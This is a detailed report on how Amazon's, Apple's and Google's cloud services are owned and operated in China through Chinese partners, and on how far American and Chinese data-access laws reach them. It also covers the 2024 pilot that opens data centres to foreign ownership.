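A licensing deadline better explains the timing of the sale. Early in 2017, according to Fox Business, the telecom ministry told foreign companies with cloud ventures that they had to apply for new operating licences by the end of the year. Analysts at Citic Securities, a Chinese broker, thought the sale could remove the last obstacles to a licence for AWS.

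The ministry's draft notice also made it risky to use a Chinese partner that looked like a front. In March 2017, more than 50 members of the US Congress had complained to China's ambassador that the draft would in effect force American companies to hand over ownership and operation of their cloud systems. Amazon then sold the equipment while the notice was still a draft, probably because the ministry was more likely to accept an operator that owned it, and not because a published rule plainly required the sale.

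The same sale might need American permission today, as an in-country transfer, if the servers contained advanced chips. The United States introduced its current controls on such chips after 2017.

Amazon stayed in the Chinese market after the sale. At the time, Dow Jones quoted estimates from the research firm IDC that put Amazon's share of the Chinese market for infrastructure as a service at 3.8 percent, compared with 5 percent for Microsoft and 40 percent for Alibaba. Cory's figure of about 7 percent for early 2020 may cover a slightly different market, but it does not suggest that Amazon's business shrank.

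### Sinnet's accounts since the sale

Sinnet reported in its 2025 annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), that the public cloud assets it bought in December 2017 had reached the end of their term and that it had disposed of them. This reduced its cloud earnings for the year by about 106 million yuan. Most of that was probably lost income from the old equipment, because Sinnet's net loss on all disposals of long-term assets was only about 10 million yuan.

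The sale is therefore good evidence of who owned those servers from 2017 until their disposal, but not of who owns the region's servers now. Sinnet recorded 255 million yuan of depreciation and amortisation in its cloud business in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024, which shows that it still had substantial cloud assets of its own. These could include newer AWS servers, but the figure also covers Sinnet's other cloud services.

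Sinnet's cloud revenue includes sales by Wushuang, an advertising subsidiary, so it does not measure the AWS business alone. Sinnet counts Wushuang as part of its cloud business because it supplies software for placing and tracking online advertisements. Sinnet's *2024年度财务决算报告* (2025) reports cloud revenue of 5.10 billion yuan for 2024, or 70 percent of the company's total revenue. Cloud revenue fell 8 percent from 2023 because Wushuang's customers had cut their budgets, even though the AWS Beijing region grew.

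Cloud revenue fell again in 2025, to 4.84 billion yuan, which was 67 percent of total revenue.

| Costs of Sinnet's cloud business, million yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advertising placements | 1,791 | 1,667 |
| Technical service fees | 1,848 | 1,649 |
| Work commissioned from other companies | 519 | 622 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 168 | 255 |
| Network bandwidth | 220 | 226 |
| Electricity | 82 | 75 |
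| Staff | 9 | 10 |
| Other | 3 | 5 |

The advertising placements almost certainly belong to Wushuang, which kept only about 2 percent of its revenue as gross profit. Wushuang's revenue must therefore have been around 1.7 billion yuan in 2025. That leaves about 3.1 billion yuan for the rest of the cloud business, which includes AWS in Beijing and several smaller services. AWS could therefore have brought in at most about 44 percent of Sinnet's revenue, below the 67 percent the headline figure might suggest.

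On the same estimate, Sinnet kept roughly 9 yuan in gross profit from every 100 yuan of this remaining revenue and spent more than 50 on technical service fees. The 2016 agreement requires Sinnet to pay Amazon for technical services, so a large part of these fees probably goes to Amazon. Sinnet does not name its biggest suppliers, but it paid the largest 1.46 billion yuan in 2025 and the next largest 1.26 billion. One of them may well be Amazon, and the other Baidu, the search company whose advertising Wushuang sells.

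Losing AWS would remove a large share of Sinnet's sales but a smaller share of its earnings. In 2025 Sinnet's data centre business had less than half the revenue of its cloud business but earned about twice as much gross profit. The company has nonetheless become dependent on Amazon, after giving an assurance in 2016 that it would not.

Sinnet's staff costs help show whether it is the kind of "thin operator" that Morrison & Foerster thought the draft notice threatened. The 10 million yuan that Sinnet recorded for cloud staff in 2025 would pay about 50 people 200,000 yuan each. That is very few people for a business that sells more than 240 cloud services, and the sum is tiny compared with the technical service fees. But it probably understates Sinnet's own work, because the company records administrative and research staff elsewhere in its accounts, and some of the work it commissioned from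 other companies, for another 622 million yuan, may involve running the region.

Sinnet also does some technical work on the platform. In 2025 it was developing an AI agent to automate routine AWS operations, and it registered two security systems it had built on Amazon's products. Outside auditors examined its controls over the AWS platform that year. This suggests that Sinnet has real duties as an operator but still buys much of its expertise.

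Sinnet as a whole lost 759 million yuan in 2025, mainly because it wrote down the value of businesses it had acquired. Wang, Gao and Tang (2026), analysts at the broker Huatai, reported that Sinnet's revenue was 1.63 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, about 11 percent less than a year earlier. That figure covers all of the company's businesses and does not show how AWS performed.

### A second operator in Ningxia

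Chinese law requires a licensed operator, but one operator can run several regions. 21Vianet, for example, runs Azure in both eastern and northern China. Amazon could presumably have asked Sinnet to run the Ningxia region too. A month before that region opened, Amazon's website still described Sinnet as the exclusive manager of its public cloud in China.

Amazon Web Services (2017) gave only general reasons for choosing NWCD when it announced the Ningxia region on 13 December. NWCD was a licensed data centre and cloud company, founded in 2015 and based in Ningxia, that would operate the region in compliance with Chinese rules. Local connections may have mattered, because Amazon was already working with Ningxia's provincial government. A second operator also makes Amazon less dependent on Sinnet. If one partnership failed, customers could move their work to the other region without leaving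 AWS.

NWCD's role is otherwise much like Sinnet's, and Amazon provides it with "technology, guidance, and expertise". The main difference is that Sinnet took over a service that was already running and later bought equipment from Amazon, whereas NWCD was the operator when its region opened.

A customer with one AWS China account can choose Beijing, Ningxia or both from the same management console. If it uses both, it has contracts with two companies and receives two sets of bills and official tax invoices. Prices for most services differ between the regions.

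This convenience requires the two operators to share at least some account information. Someone must run the system that recognises a customer in both regions, and anyone with administrative access to it may have some power over both companies' customers. Amazon says in its announcement only that Sinnet and NWCD work together.

Ownership in Ningxia is harder to establish. The Reuters story from November 2017 briefly mentions that AWS had a separate "hardware venture" with the provincial government. That venture might have built the data centres, bought the servers or both, and it could have leased them to NWCD. Amazon's launch announcement identifies NWCD as the operator, but that does not establish who built the data centres or who owns the servers and NWCD itself.

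Amazon's explanation for the Beijing sale is only weak evidence of who owned the servers in Ningxia. If Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning the servers behind a cloud service, Amazon could not have owned those in Ningxia directly. But Amazon mentioned only "certain technology", and a hardware venture with the government might have given it a share in equipment it could not own alone. The Ningxia region is clearly Chinese-operated, but this evidence is not enough to call it either foreign-owned or Chinese-owned.

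### What Amazon does itself

Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing), Amazon's Chinese subsidiary, authorises Sinnet to offer AWS. It has also rented racks and owned and sold servers. In 2016 it had registered capital of $92 million. Its legal representative, the person who can legally bind a Chinese company, was the AWS executive Adam Selipsky, so Amazon's management supervised the subsidiary directly.

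The subsidiary's registered business then covered software and hardware development, technical services, consulting, and the wholesale and import of computer equipment. That let it import servers and advise Sinnet on using them, but not run a data centre or provide telecom services to the public.

Amazon's support for its operators is the hardest part of the arrangement to judge. Under the 2016 agreement as Sinnet described it, "guidance" could mean answering questions by telephone, and "technical services" could include signing in to live systems to repair them. Customers have less formal contact with Amazon because their contracts are with Sinnet and NWCD. Whatever law governs those contracts, both operators must obey orders from Chinese authorities, as Sinnet did in 2017.

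In April 2025 Amazon launched a dedicated zone in Beijing for carmakers, according to Sinnet's annual report. The zone offers virtual machines, storage and private networks for work on connected cars and driver assistance. Carmakers can use Amazon's technology there while keeping their data in China.

As with Azure, customers need a separate global account to use AWS regions outside China. A Chinese company that rents Amazon's chips abroad therefore does so outside the systems that Sinnet and NWCD run. Amazon's customer guidance does not identify any of its China subsidiaries as the seller of these accounts. The Beijing subsidiary's registered business would let it advise customers about them, but that is not evidence that it sells them.

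## Apple's iCloud in Guizhou and who can be ordered to hand over data

iCloud is Apple's online storage for consumers. People use it to keep photos, documents, email and copies of their phones, and nobody can rent a virtual machine on it, so it is a different product from Azure or AWS. In mainland China, though, it has the same division of roles, with a Chinese company as operator and Apple as technology provider. More is also known about its encryption keys and about police demands for its data.

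### The change of operator in 2018

On 10 January 2018 Apple announced that Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a state-owned data company in the south-western province of Guizhou, would take over iCloud for mainland accounts from 28 February. The two companies had formed a partnership in July 2017 to build a $1 billion data centre in the province, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). GCBD would manage the centre with technical support from Apple. Apple said it had "advocated against iCloud being subject to these laws" without success, according to MacRumors (2018).

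MacRumors attributed the transfer to laws that require foreign companies to store data in China. The main one, the Cybersecurity Law, took effect in June 2017. It requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to keep personal information and "important data" from China inside the country. The term means systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, the economy or people's livelihoods. It is unclear whether iCloud counted as such a system in 2018. Later rules covered more companies. By January 2023, Microsoft was telling customers that any company handling the personal information of more than a million people had to pass a government security assessment before sending such information abroad. Regulators relaxed some of the rules' thresholds in March 2024.

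A storage rule explains why Apple moved the data, but Apple could have obeyed it and still run the service itself from Guizhou. It more likely gave up the operator's role because a foreign company could not in practice get the required telecom licence.

Apple has used "GCBD" for two companies. It means Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Industry Development in one undated version of Apple's Chinese guidelines for police, and AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology in Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, revised on 14 September 2026. The terms let GCBD transfer the contract to a wholly owned subsidiary, which may be how AIPO Cloud became the operator.

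Under these terms, GCBD is the sole provider of iCloud on the mainland. Apple's subsidiary in Guizhou and its American parent, Apple Inc., may support it, and when they do, they are legally treated as "an additional party" to the contract. Apple also keeps the account users sign in with, which is not part of GCBD's service. Chinese law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing.

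A third company, the state-owned carrier China Telecom, may store the files themselves. GCBD signed an infrastructure agreement with it in June 2018, according to China Telecom's *云上贵州联手中国电信 国家存储网络为iCloud打造毫秒级体验* (2018). China Telecom would store iCloud data across a network of linked storage sites around the country, so that users could reach a nearby copy. A photo in the Guizhou-run iCloud could therefore be stored in another province, and China Telecom would not need the encryption keys to store it.

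### From a photo to a key

iCloud protects a photo with several layers of keys. The user's phone generates a key for the photo's record and scrambles the photo before uploading it. It also locks the record's key under a higher one, called a service key, which is unique to that user. Apple designed the system so that the phone generates the service key too.

Under Apple's standard protection, the phone then uploads most service keys to hardware security modules in the data centre, the same type of tamper-resistant device that Azure offers its customers. The modules make the keys available after the user signs in, so people can view their photos in a web browser and Apple can help them if they lose their phone. The service can also decrypt the data without the phone.

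Apple gives 14 categories of data, including health records and saved passwords, the stronger protection of end-to-end encryption, in which only the user's own devices can use the keys. Ordinary phone backups are not among them. Messages between iPhones travel with end-to-end encryption, but a backup can include copies of them, along with photos and data from other apps. The backup may therefore be the most valuable file in the account for an investigator.

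Apple's American data centres hold the keys to the data that Apple can decrypt, according to its *Legal Process Guidelines* (2025) for police in the United States. Its Chinese-language guidelines for police outside the United States contain the same sentence. But there Apple also tells police to send requests about mainland iCloud accounts to GCBD, so the sentence probably describes only the accounts that Apple runs itself.

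For mainland accounts, however, MacRumors reported that the keys moved to GCBD's servers together with the data. A month before the transfer, *Apple in China* (2018), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, had pointed out that neither Apple's legal explanation nor the Chinese press's talk of faster service showed how secure the data would be. Apple answered that it controlled the keys and would allow no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways around the encryption.

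Apple could control the keys in this sense even if they were in Guizhou. It could write the modules' software and decide which requests they process, while GCBD's staff maintained the machines. But someone who runs the surrounding servers may be able to fake a request from a signed-in user, and the module would then unlock the data without revealing its key. Whether GCBD can do this depends on its administrative access, which Apple has not described in detail. Users accept in the terms that GCBD "may have access to data that you store on this Service".

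### The *New York Times* investigation

*Censorship, Surveillance and Profits*, a May 2021 *New York Times* investigation by Jack Nicas, Raymond Zhong and Daisuke Wakabayashi, is the most detailed outside account of the arrangement. It is based on internal Apple documents, court filings, and interviews with 17 current and former Apple employees and four security experts.

They reported that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers in the Guizhou data centre and that Apple had agreed to keep the keys there. Apple normally used security modules from the French company Thales, but two employees said China would not approve them. Apple therefore designed its own. Documents from early 2020 showed that it planned to build them with an older version of the iPhone's operating system and inexpensive hardware designed for the Apple TV. The security experts worried that such devices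 would be easier to break into.

Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data in China. It said it still controlled the keys, that some of the documents were out of date, and that its Chinese data centres had its newest protections.

The reporters found no proof that the Chinese government had read anyone's data through the data centre. They had strong evidence, from documents and several employees, of where the keys were and who ran the building. Their evidence about the security modules is weaker, because a plan from early 2020 does not establish what Apple installed. Apple disputed how secure the system was, but its reply is compatible with most of the report, since a company can control the software on a device in someone else's building.

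The investigation also suggested a legal motive for the arrangement. American law generally bars American providers from giving account contents directly to a foreign government that has no suitable agreement with the United States. A person who helped design the arrangement told the newspaper that Apple believed it was shielded from that law because Chinese authorities would ask GCBD for the data.

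### Whether mainland users can keep the keys themselves

In December 2022 Apple announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption from 14 categories of data to 23, adding backups, photos, notes and most other files. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected the setting to come to China, according to iMore's *iCloud's new end-to-end encryption feature is coming to China*.

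Current evidence suggests that Apple and GCBD offer Advanced Data Protection in mainland China. The September 2026 terms for mainland users include a clause on the feature, under which backups are end-to-end encrypted and GCBD cannot recover the data of a user who loses every means of access. Where a feature comes from Apple alone, such as access for heirs, the terms exclude it from GCBD's service, but the clause on Advanced Data Protection contains no such exclusion. A test on a mainland account would be better proof, because a contract can describe a feature that some users cannot switch on.

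Apple's general help pages do not make clear whether Advanced Data Protection is available in China. *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud* says the feature "may not be available in all countries or regions" but names none. *How to turn on Advanced Data Protection for iCloud* lists no exclusion for China, but it also lists none for Britain, where Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in February 2025.

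When a user switches the setting on, the phone sends the security modules a command to delete their copies of the service keys, a deletion Apple describes as immediate and permanent. The phone then makes new service keys for future data and never uploads them. Someone who had already copied an old key and the old scrambled files could still read those files, but not anything the user saved afterwards.

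With the setting on, the service can still read email, contacts and calendars, because they have to work with other companies' systems. It can also read some details about files, such as when they were last changed. Children's accounts and accounts managed by an employer or school cannot use the setting. Users still depend on Apple, which writes the phone's software. The setting is also optional, so it doesn't protect the many people who never turn it on.

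### What Chinese police have received

Apple publishes figures on government requests every six months. In the first half of 2019, it gave China data on more accounts than it gave any other country, TechNode (2020) reported. China's 25 requests covered nearly 15,700 accounts, but Apple provided content (photos, emails or backups) in only one case. The rest of the data was information such as names and addresses. The *New York Times* counted nine cases in which Apple had provided content to China in the three years after the Cybersecurity Law took effect.

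The figure is now far higher. Apple reported receiving 441 requests from mainland China, covering 2,461 accounts, from July to December 2025, and providing content in 293 cases.

| Account requests to Apple, July–December 2025 | Received | Challenged or rejected | Content provided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainland China | 441 | 3 | 293 |
| Japan | 843 | 96 | 0 |
| Germany | 3,121 | 215 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3,296 | 19 | 2 |
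| Brazil | 3,952 | 310 | 1,942 |
| United States | 16,809 | 3,043 | 7,845 |

Apple rarely challenged Chinese requests, but it challenged about the same small share of British ones, so this alone is poor evidence of special treatment. The difference in how often it provided content is more striking. Apple says foreign requests for content must comply with American privacy law, and this kept the numbers near zero for Japan and most of Europe. The higher Chinese figure would make sense if it included requests that GCBD received and answered under Chinese law, but Apple does not say whether it counts those. This explanation is also uncertain because Apple provided content in many more cases in Brazil than in China, without any arrangement there like the one in Guizhou.

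If the report leaves out GCBD's requests, the true total for mainland users is even higher. Secret requests are another gap in the report. Apple has a separate table for American national security orders but none for orders from China's state security agencies. In the same six months, it reported between 500 and 999 orders for content under the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, covering at least 77,500 accounts.

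### The American law

Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever it is stored. The American law, the CLOUD Act of March 2018, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the existing law did not apply to data abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case on 27 February 2018, the day before Apple's transfer took effect, but Congress changed the law before the court could rule.

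A provider subject to American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. To obtain the contents of an account from Apple, an American agency still normally needs a search warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. The Act does not require companies to build a way to decrypt data they cannot read.

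"Control" is hard to apply to a China region because the Act does not define it and American courts have applied it differently in civil cases. Some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice, which makes administrative access and the relations between the companies relevant.

### The Chinese laws

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance". Amnesty International argues that GCBD therefore has to provide a user's data in a criminal investigation and has few, if any, workable legal ways to refuse. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires organisations to cooperate when these agencies collect data for national security or criminal cases. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but police can approve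 such a demand themselves, without a judge's warrant.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also places a general duty on organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law". Western governments often cite it as proof that any Chinese company must spy on request. Lawyers for the Chinese telecom company Huawei have answered that the law does not authorise the state to demand backdoors in products. This dispute matters less for iCloud because ordinary police powers already cover files on a server in Guizhou.

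The Data Security Law also bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban for personal information. A company that breaks the Data Security Law's ban can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, and may lose its business licence.

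American courts do not treat such a ban as a complete excuse. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law of this type did not remove an American court's power to order a company to produce evidence, though judges should weigh the foreign country's interests. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean finance. The banks argued that Chinese law required the Americans to request the records through the two countries' legal assistance agreement. The banks were subject to the order because they did business with the American financial system, which GCBD apparently does not do.

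### Two orders for one spreadsheet

Suppose a resident of Guiyang keeps a spreadsheet in iCloud under standard protection, and prosecutors in New York and police in Guiyang both want it for a fraud case.

The police email their demand to GCBD at the address in Apple's guidelines. GCBD finds the file and must provide it. If its staff can use the security modules, they can decrypt the spreadsheet themselves. If they need help from Apple's subsidiary in Guizhou, the police can order that company to cooperate too, because it is also in China. American privacy law doesn't prevent this as long as Apple Inc. takes no part.

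The prosecutors cannot easily compel GCBD, so they serve a warrant on Apple Inc. in California. Apple can reply that GCBD is the sole provider and that the file is on GCBD's or China Telecom's disks. Prosecutors can answer that Apple wrote the software, supports the service and says it controls the keys. Apple's claim to control the keys reassures users who fear the Chinese government, but it weakens Apple's argument that it has no control under the CLOUD Act.

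Even if the prosecutors won, Apple might need someone in Guizhou to fetch the file, and the Data Security Law would forbid that person to send it for an American investigation without approval from the Chinese authorities. Apple Inc. could then face contempt in New York for withholding the file, or its Chinese subsidiary could face penalties in China for sending it. If an engineer in California could fetch the file, Apple would not need anyone in Guizhou, but its business in China would still be at risk. The prosecutors could instead request the file under the legal assistance agreement, which lets the Chinese authorities decide whether to help.

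The answer changes with the operator and the keys.

| Who runs the service and who can use the keys | American order to the Western company | Chinese order to companies in China |
|---|---|---|
| Western company runs it and keeps data and keys in the United States, as with iCloud before 2018 | Probably yields the readable file | Yields little; police need American cooperation |
| Chinese operator, with usable keys in China | Uncertain, and conflicts with Chinese law | Probably yields the readable file |
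| Chinese operator, but only staff in the United States can use the keys | May yield the key without the file | Yields the scrambled file without the key |
| Chinese operator, and only the user has the keys | Yields no readable file | Yields the scrambled file and some account details |

In the third arrangement, neither government could read the spreadsheet by giving orders only to companies on its own territory. Apple could have sought such a design by keeping the mainland keys in America. China could still have pressured Apple through the company's factories and phone sales in China, so the protection would have lasted only as long as Apple was willing to resist.

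The same questions apply to a business file in Azure's or AWS's China region, where 21Vianet, Sinnet or NWCD takes GCBD's place. But a rented machine has to decrypt a file to process it, so Chinese police could order the operator to copy the file from memory even if only the customer holds the keys to the stored copy. iCloud can avoid this risk for files under Advanced Data Protection because the user's phone decrypts them. To read one of those files, investigators have to get the phone or its owner's cooperation.

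## Who may own a data centre in China: Google's cancelled plan, Chindata and the 2024 pilot

A Chinese company operates each of the services described so far. Since 2024, China has also allowed a foreign company to own a data centre business outright in four areas and hold the approval to run it. Two earlier cases help show how much control such ownership would bring. Google planned a cloud for China that a local partner would have controlled, and Bain Capital, an American investment firm, owned Chinese data centres whose main customer was a Chinese internet company.

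### Google's Isolated Region

In about 2017, Google began talks with Chinese firms about partnering to offer its main data storage service in China, according to Gallagher and Bergen, two Bloomberg reporters. In early 2018, Google started a larger project, Isolated Region, for places with strict laws on personal data, such as China and the European Union. Hundreds of employees worked on it before Google shut it down in May 2020. The reporters' account relies mainly on two unnamed employees.

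Google would have set up the cloud service, but a third party, such as a local company or a government agency, would have controlled it. In China, the partner would have had physical and administrative control over users' data. A barrier would have separated the service from the rest of Google's network.

The barrier would have kept the partner, and any authority that could give it orders, away from the emails, documents and photographs of Google's other users. Google also hoped to reassure foreign customers who feared secret American surveillance, a fear that grew after the CLOUD Act. If only the partner could reach the data, Google could argue that it had no "possession, custody, or control" of it. That argument would have been weaker if Google's engineers could still sign in to make repairs, or if Google held any encryption keys. Gallagher and Bergen do not say whether the plan allowed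 either.

Google would therefore have owned the software and given up most other kinds of control. Microsoft and Amazon are in much the same position. Their published agreements are contracts with a licensed operator, although Gallagher and Bergen call the arrangements joint ventures.

Google paused the Chinese part of the project in January 2019 and turned to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The two employees said Google ended the whole project partly because of political tensions, which the pandemic had made worse. Google denied that either the tensions or the pandemic was the reason. Its spokeswoman said "other approaches" had offered better outcomes, but would not describe them.

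Her denial concerns the closure in 2020. The Chinese plan had stopped 16 months earlier, so the pandemic cannot explain why it stopped. Thomas Kurian took charge of Google's cloud business in the month the plan was paused, and one person involved said he soon shut down most of the business's efforts in China. Relations between the US and Chinese governments were worsening, and leaks about a censored Chinese version of Google's search engine had drawn attention to the company's plans in China. Some employees also questioned the cloud project, though it is not known whether this affected the decision. There is no evidence in the account that Chinese regulators rejected the plan, which gave a local partner the kind of role they wanted.

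### Chindata and the limits of a landlord's control

Bain Capital bought the business that became Chindata in 2019, according to a Reuters story carried by WHBL, an American radio station. Chindata's shares traded on Nasdaq until December 2023, when Bain and other investors took the company private. The deal valued Chindata at about $3.16 billion, according to Maples Group, a law firm that advised it. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, provided 86 percent of Chindata's revenue in 2022, according to a second-hand report on VTNews, a site that summarises news.

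Many investors in data centres got around the limits on foreign ownership by using a "variable interest entity" like VNET's, according to *Breaking barriers*, a guide to the pilot by the law firm White & Case. The investor's Chinese subsidiary owned the buildings and equipment and leased them to the Chinese company that held the licence. *Breaking barriers* does not name Chindata, but it says the structure was especially common among companies listed abroad, so Chindata probably used something similar.

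The licence shows little about what its holder does, because a landlord and a cloud provider can hold the same one and have very different powers over the data in a building. The telecom catalogue's definition of data centre business, reproduced by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun (2023), covers housing a customer's servers, maintaining them, and renting out servers or storage. The same category includes cloud services.

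Chindata planned, built and ran large data centres. Bain also described it as operating "hyper-density IT cluster infrastructure", which probably means buildings that can power and cool many closely packed servers, though it could mean the servers themselves. In this kind of business, a large tenant usually rents a hall or a whole building with guaranteed power and cooling, and installs its own servers and software. Chindata was "carrier-neutral", which means that tenants could choose which telecom company connected them.

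Such a landlord can cut off the electricity to every machine in the hall or refuse to let the tenant's engineers in. It could also let in someone else, who might remove a disk. It can tell from the electricity meter roughly how hard the machines are working.

The landlord cannot sign in to the servers, change the software or suspend an individual user's account. A stolen disk would be unreadable if the tenant had encrypted it and kept the key elsewhere. Cutting the power would be a poor way to pressure a customer that provides most of the landlord's income. Chinese police who wanted a ByteDance user's messages would have had to go to ByteDance, and an American court order to Bain would probably have produced leases and electricity bills rather than messages.

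This complicates estimates of how much of the world's computing American companies operate. Richardson and colleagues count a company that runs a data centre as its operator, so an American-owned landlord could count as the operator of a building in which a Chinese company controlled all the computing.

On 10 September 2025 Bain Capital (2025) announced that WinTriX, the company through which it held Chindata, would sell all its equity in the China business for $4 billion. Bain called the deal the largest ever merger or acquisition in China's data centre industry. The buyers, led by the Chinese industrial company HEC, included insurers and local government funds. PE Insights' *Bain Capital strikes $3.9bn deal to sell China data centre arm* put the enterprise value at 36 billion yuan, or about $5 billion. Enterprise value normally includes a company's debts, which may explain why this figure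 is higher than Bain's. HEC and its controlling shareholder were to provide 7.5 billion yuan of new capital.

The parties expected to complete the deal in early 2026, once regulators had cleared it, and Private Equity Wire's *Bain Capital completes $4bn strategic sale of WinTriX's China Business* reported that they had. A Bain spokesperson had recommended HEC for its liquid cooling materials, energy storage technology and green power supply, all of which a landlord provides.

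Bain sold after China had begun to allow full foreign ownership of data centres in some places. That does not show that the new rules were inadequate, because investment firms normally sell the companies they buy, and Bain said it had created value over seven years. The sale moved the buildings from American to Chinese ownership but would not by itself have changed who could read ByteDance's data.

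### What the pilot allows

The telecom ministry announced the pilot on 8 April 2024, after trying smaller openings. Han Kun (2024) lists one from February 2021 that let companies in Hainan, an island province in the south, offer data centre services to users there and abroad. Another, from November 2023, removed the foreign ownership cap in Beijing for app stores and some internet access services.

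*Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's Notice on Launching Pilot Work* (2024), Sabio's English translation of the notice, lists the services for which the ministry removed the cap. A lawyers' guide on the website Mondaq lists some that are still capped.

| Service | Highest foreign share in the pilot areas |
|---|---|
| Data centres | 100% |
| Content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to users | 100% |
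| Internet access | 100%, for users in the same area only |
| Online data and transaction processing | 100% |
| Publishing platforms and delivery of information | 100%, except for news, online publishing, audio and video, and internet culture |
| Information protection and processing | 100% |
| Search, online communities and instant messaging | 50% |
| Encoding and protocol conversion | 50% |

The notice does not name cloud computing, but a full data centre licence covers it. Bird & Bird's *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)* explains that companies can also apply for a licence limited to the cloud. Another article on Mondaq concluded that a wholly foreign-owned cloud service had become feasible. That reading is sound, but the ministry still decides on each application.

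The pilot covers all of Beijing and Shenzhen, nearly all of Hainan province and, in Shanghai, Pudong and the Lin-gang Special Area. A company must register in one of these areas and keep all its facilities there, including any that it rents, but it can sell data centre services to customers anywhere in China. A Chinese company with a nationwide licence can build in many provinces, while a foreign one that wants data centres in both Beijing and Shanghai needs a separate company and approval in each.

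Amazon's Ningxia region and Apple's Guizhou data centre are both outside the pilot areas. Sinnet runs AWS from facilities "in and around" Beijing, and any outside the city boundary would not qualify. Microsoft would have to check the address of every Azure building in eastern and northern China. Bringing a whole service into the pilot could therefore mean moving servers as well as changing contracts.

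White & Case expected approvals to last five years and to have the same legal effect as an ordinary licence. In practice, applicants need registered capital of at least 10 million yuan, a small sum for a cloud company. Officials also inspect the site, so an applicant must have a building and equipment before it gets permission to use them commercially.

The ministry may also shorten the list of services or end the pilot early in an area where companies often break the law or the authorities cannot supervise them adequately. The local government would then have to organise the transfer of existing users. A company considering a large investment therefore has to allow for the risk that other companies' violations could close its market.

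### Who has received approval

The ministry let the four areas begin the pilot on 23 October 2024 and issued the first 13 approvals in February 2025. Four went to companies in Beijing, four to companies in Shanghai, three to companies in Shenzhen and two to companies in Hainan, according to the Shanghai government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025). The law firm White & Case identified the German industrial company Siemens, the business information company Dun & Bradstreet and the German IT company T-Systems among them. Its lawyers understood from conversations with officials that most of the 13 could offer information services and that none appeared to be a data centre operator.

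By 3 June 2026, 166 foreign-invested companies had received pilot approval to offer value-added telecom services, according to *166家外资企业获增值电信业务经营试点批复* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The approvals covered services including data centres, internet access and information services. Xinhua did not report how many companies had approval for each, so the number allowed to run data centres may be much smaller than 166.

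The ministry also counted more than 3,100 telecom companies with foreign investment across China, compared with the about 30 that Cory reported for 2009. The ministry's total covers all ten categories of value-added services and includes companies outside the pilot.

The notice promised to add more areas "in due time", but in June 2026 the ministry still listed only the original four.

These sources do not name Microsoft, Amazon or Google as an applicant or approval holder. China Daily's *Foreign access to value-added telecom services expanded* (2024) named Tesla and subsidiaries of HSBC and Siemens as participants in Shanghai. China Briefing's *China New Pilot Program Removes Foreign Ownership Caps* reported that Apple was interested, but GCBD still provided iCloud on the mainland in September 2026. 21Vianet was still signing Azure's customers in June 2026. One of the large American providers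 could have applied privately, or have a subsidiary among the unnamed 166, but there is no public sign that any of them has replaced its Chinese operator.

Unity, an American company that makes software for building video games, shows why a smaller company might apply. Another company used to handle the data centre and content delivery parts of its Chinese business. With its own approval, Unity's Shanghai subsidiary would keep the revenue and profit from those parts, its government affairs director told Yicai Global.

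A large cloud provider has more to lose by changing. It would have to move customers to new contracts, perhaps move equipment, and pay for the sales and support that its operator now provides. It would also face strong local competitors. Yang Guang, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, said that the newly opened sectors were already fiercely contested and that he did not expect a significant effect on the domestic market (Jiang, 2026, *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs*). Microsoft's agreement with VNET ends in 2027, which gives it a natural date for a decision.

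### The trade dispute

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) sent its annual report on foreign trade barriers to Congress on 31 March 2026. According to *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026), USTR complains in the report that foreign companies established in China cannot provide cloud services directly and must form contractual partnerships with Chinese firms. USTR also objects to Chinese laws that keep data in the country.

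The first complaint is still accurate for most of China. It no longer matches the published rules in the pilot areas, although American officials could reasonably answer that no large American cloud provider is known to have benefited.

The United States has also complained about limits on selling cloud services into China from abroad, as CircleID's *U.S. Expresses Concerns Over China's Internet Regulatory Regime, In New Report* (2017) reported. The pilot leaves these limits in place, because it requires a company's facilities to be in the pilot area. An American provider gains no new right to serve customers in Shanghai from data centres in Singapore.

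Geist, a critic of the American position, objects that USTR treats any rule that disadvantages American cloud companies as a trade barrier, whether or not it has a real security purpose. He also notes that the report never mentions the CLOUD Act, which has led some governments to prefer providers outside American jurisdiction. This is a fair criticism of the report overall, but it explains less about China, which limited foreign data centre companies before the Act existed.

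China presents the pilot as a voluntary step beyond its existing promises. Xinhua says the ministry is building on China's WTO commitments and aligning with demanding international trade rules. This fits Chinese lawyers' view that China never promised to open data centres to foreigners. The ministry says it will admit more foreign companies, but in a planned way that protects market order and security.

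The United States has meanwhile moved towards tighter restrictions. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, said it was considering barring Chinese telecom carriers from operating data centres in the country, the South China Morning Post reported. A ban would weaken Cory's argument that Chinese cloud companies face no comparable barrier in America, at least for those that are also carriers.

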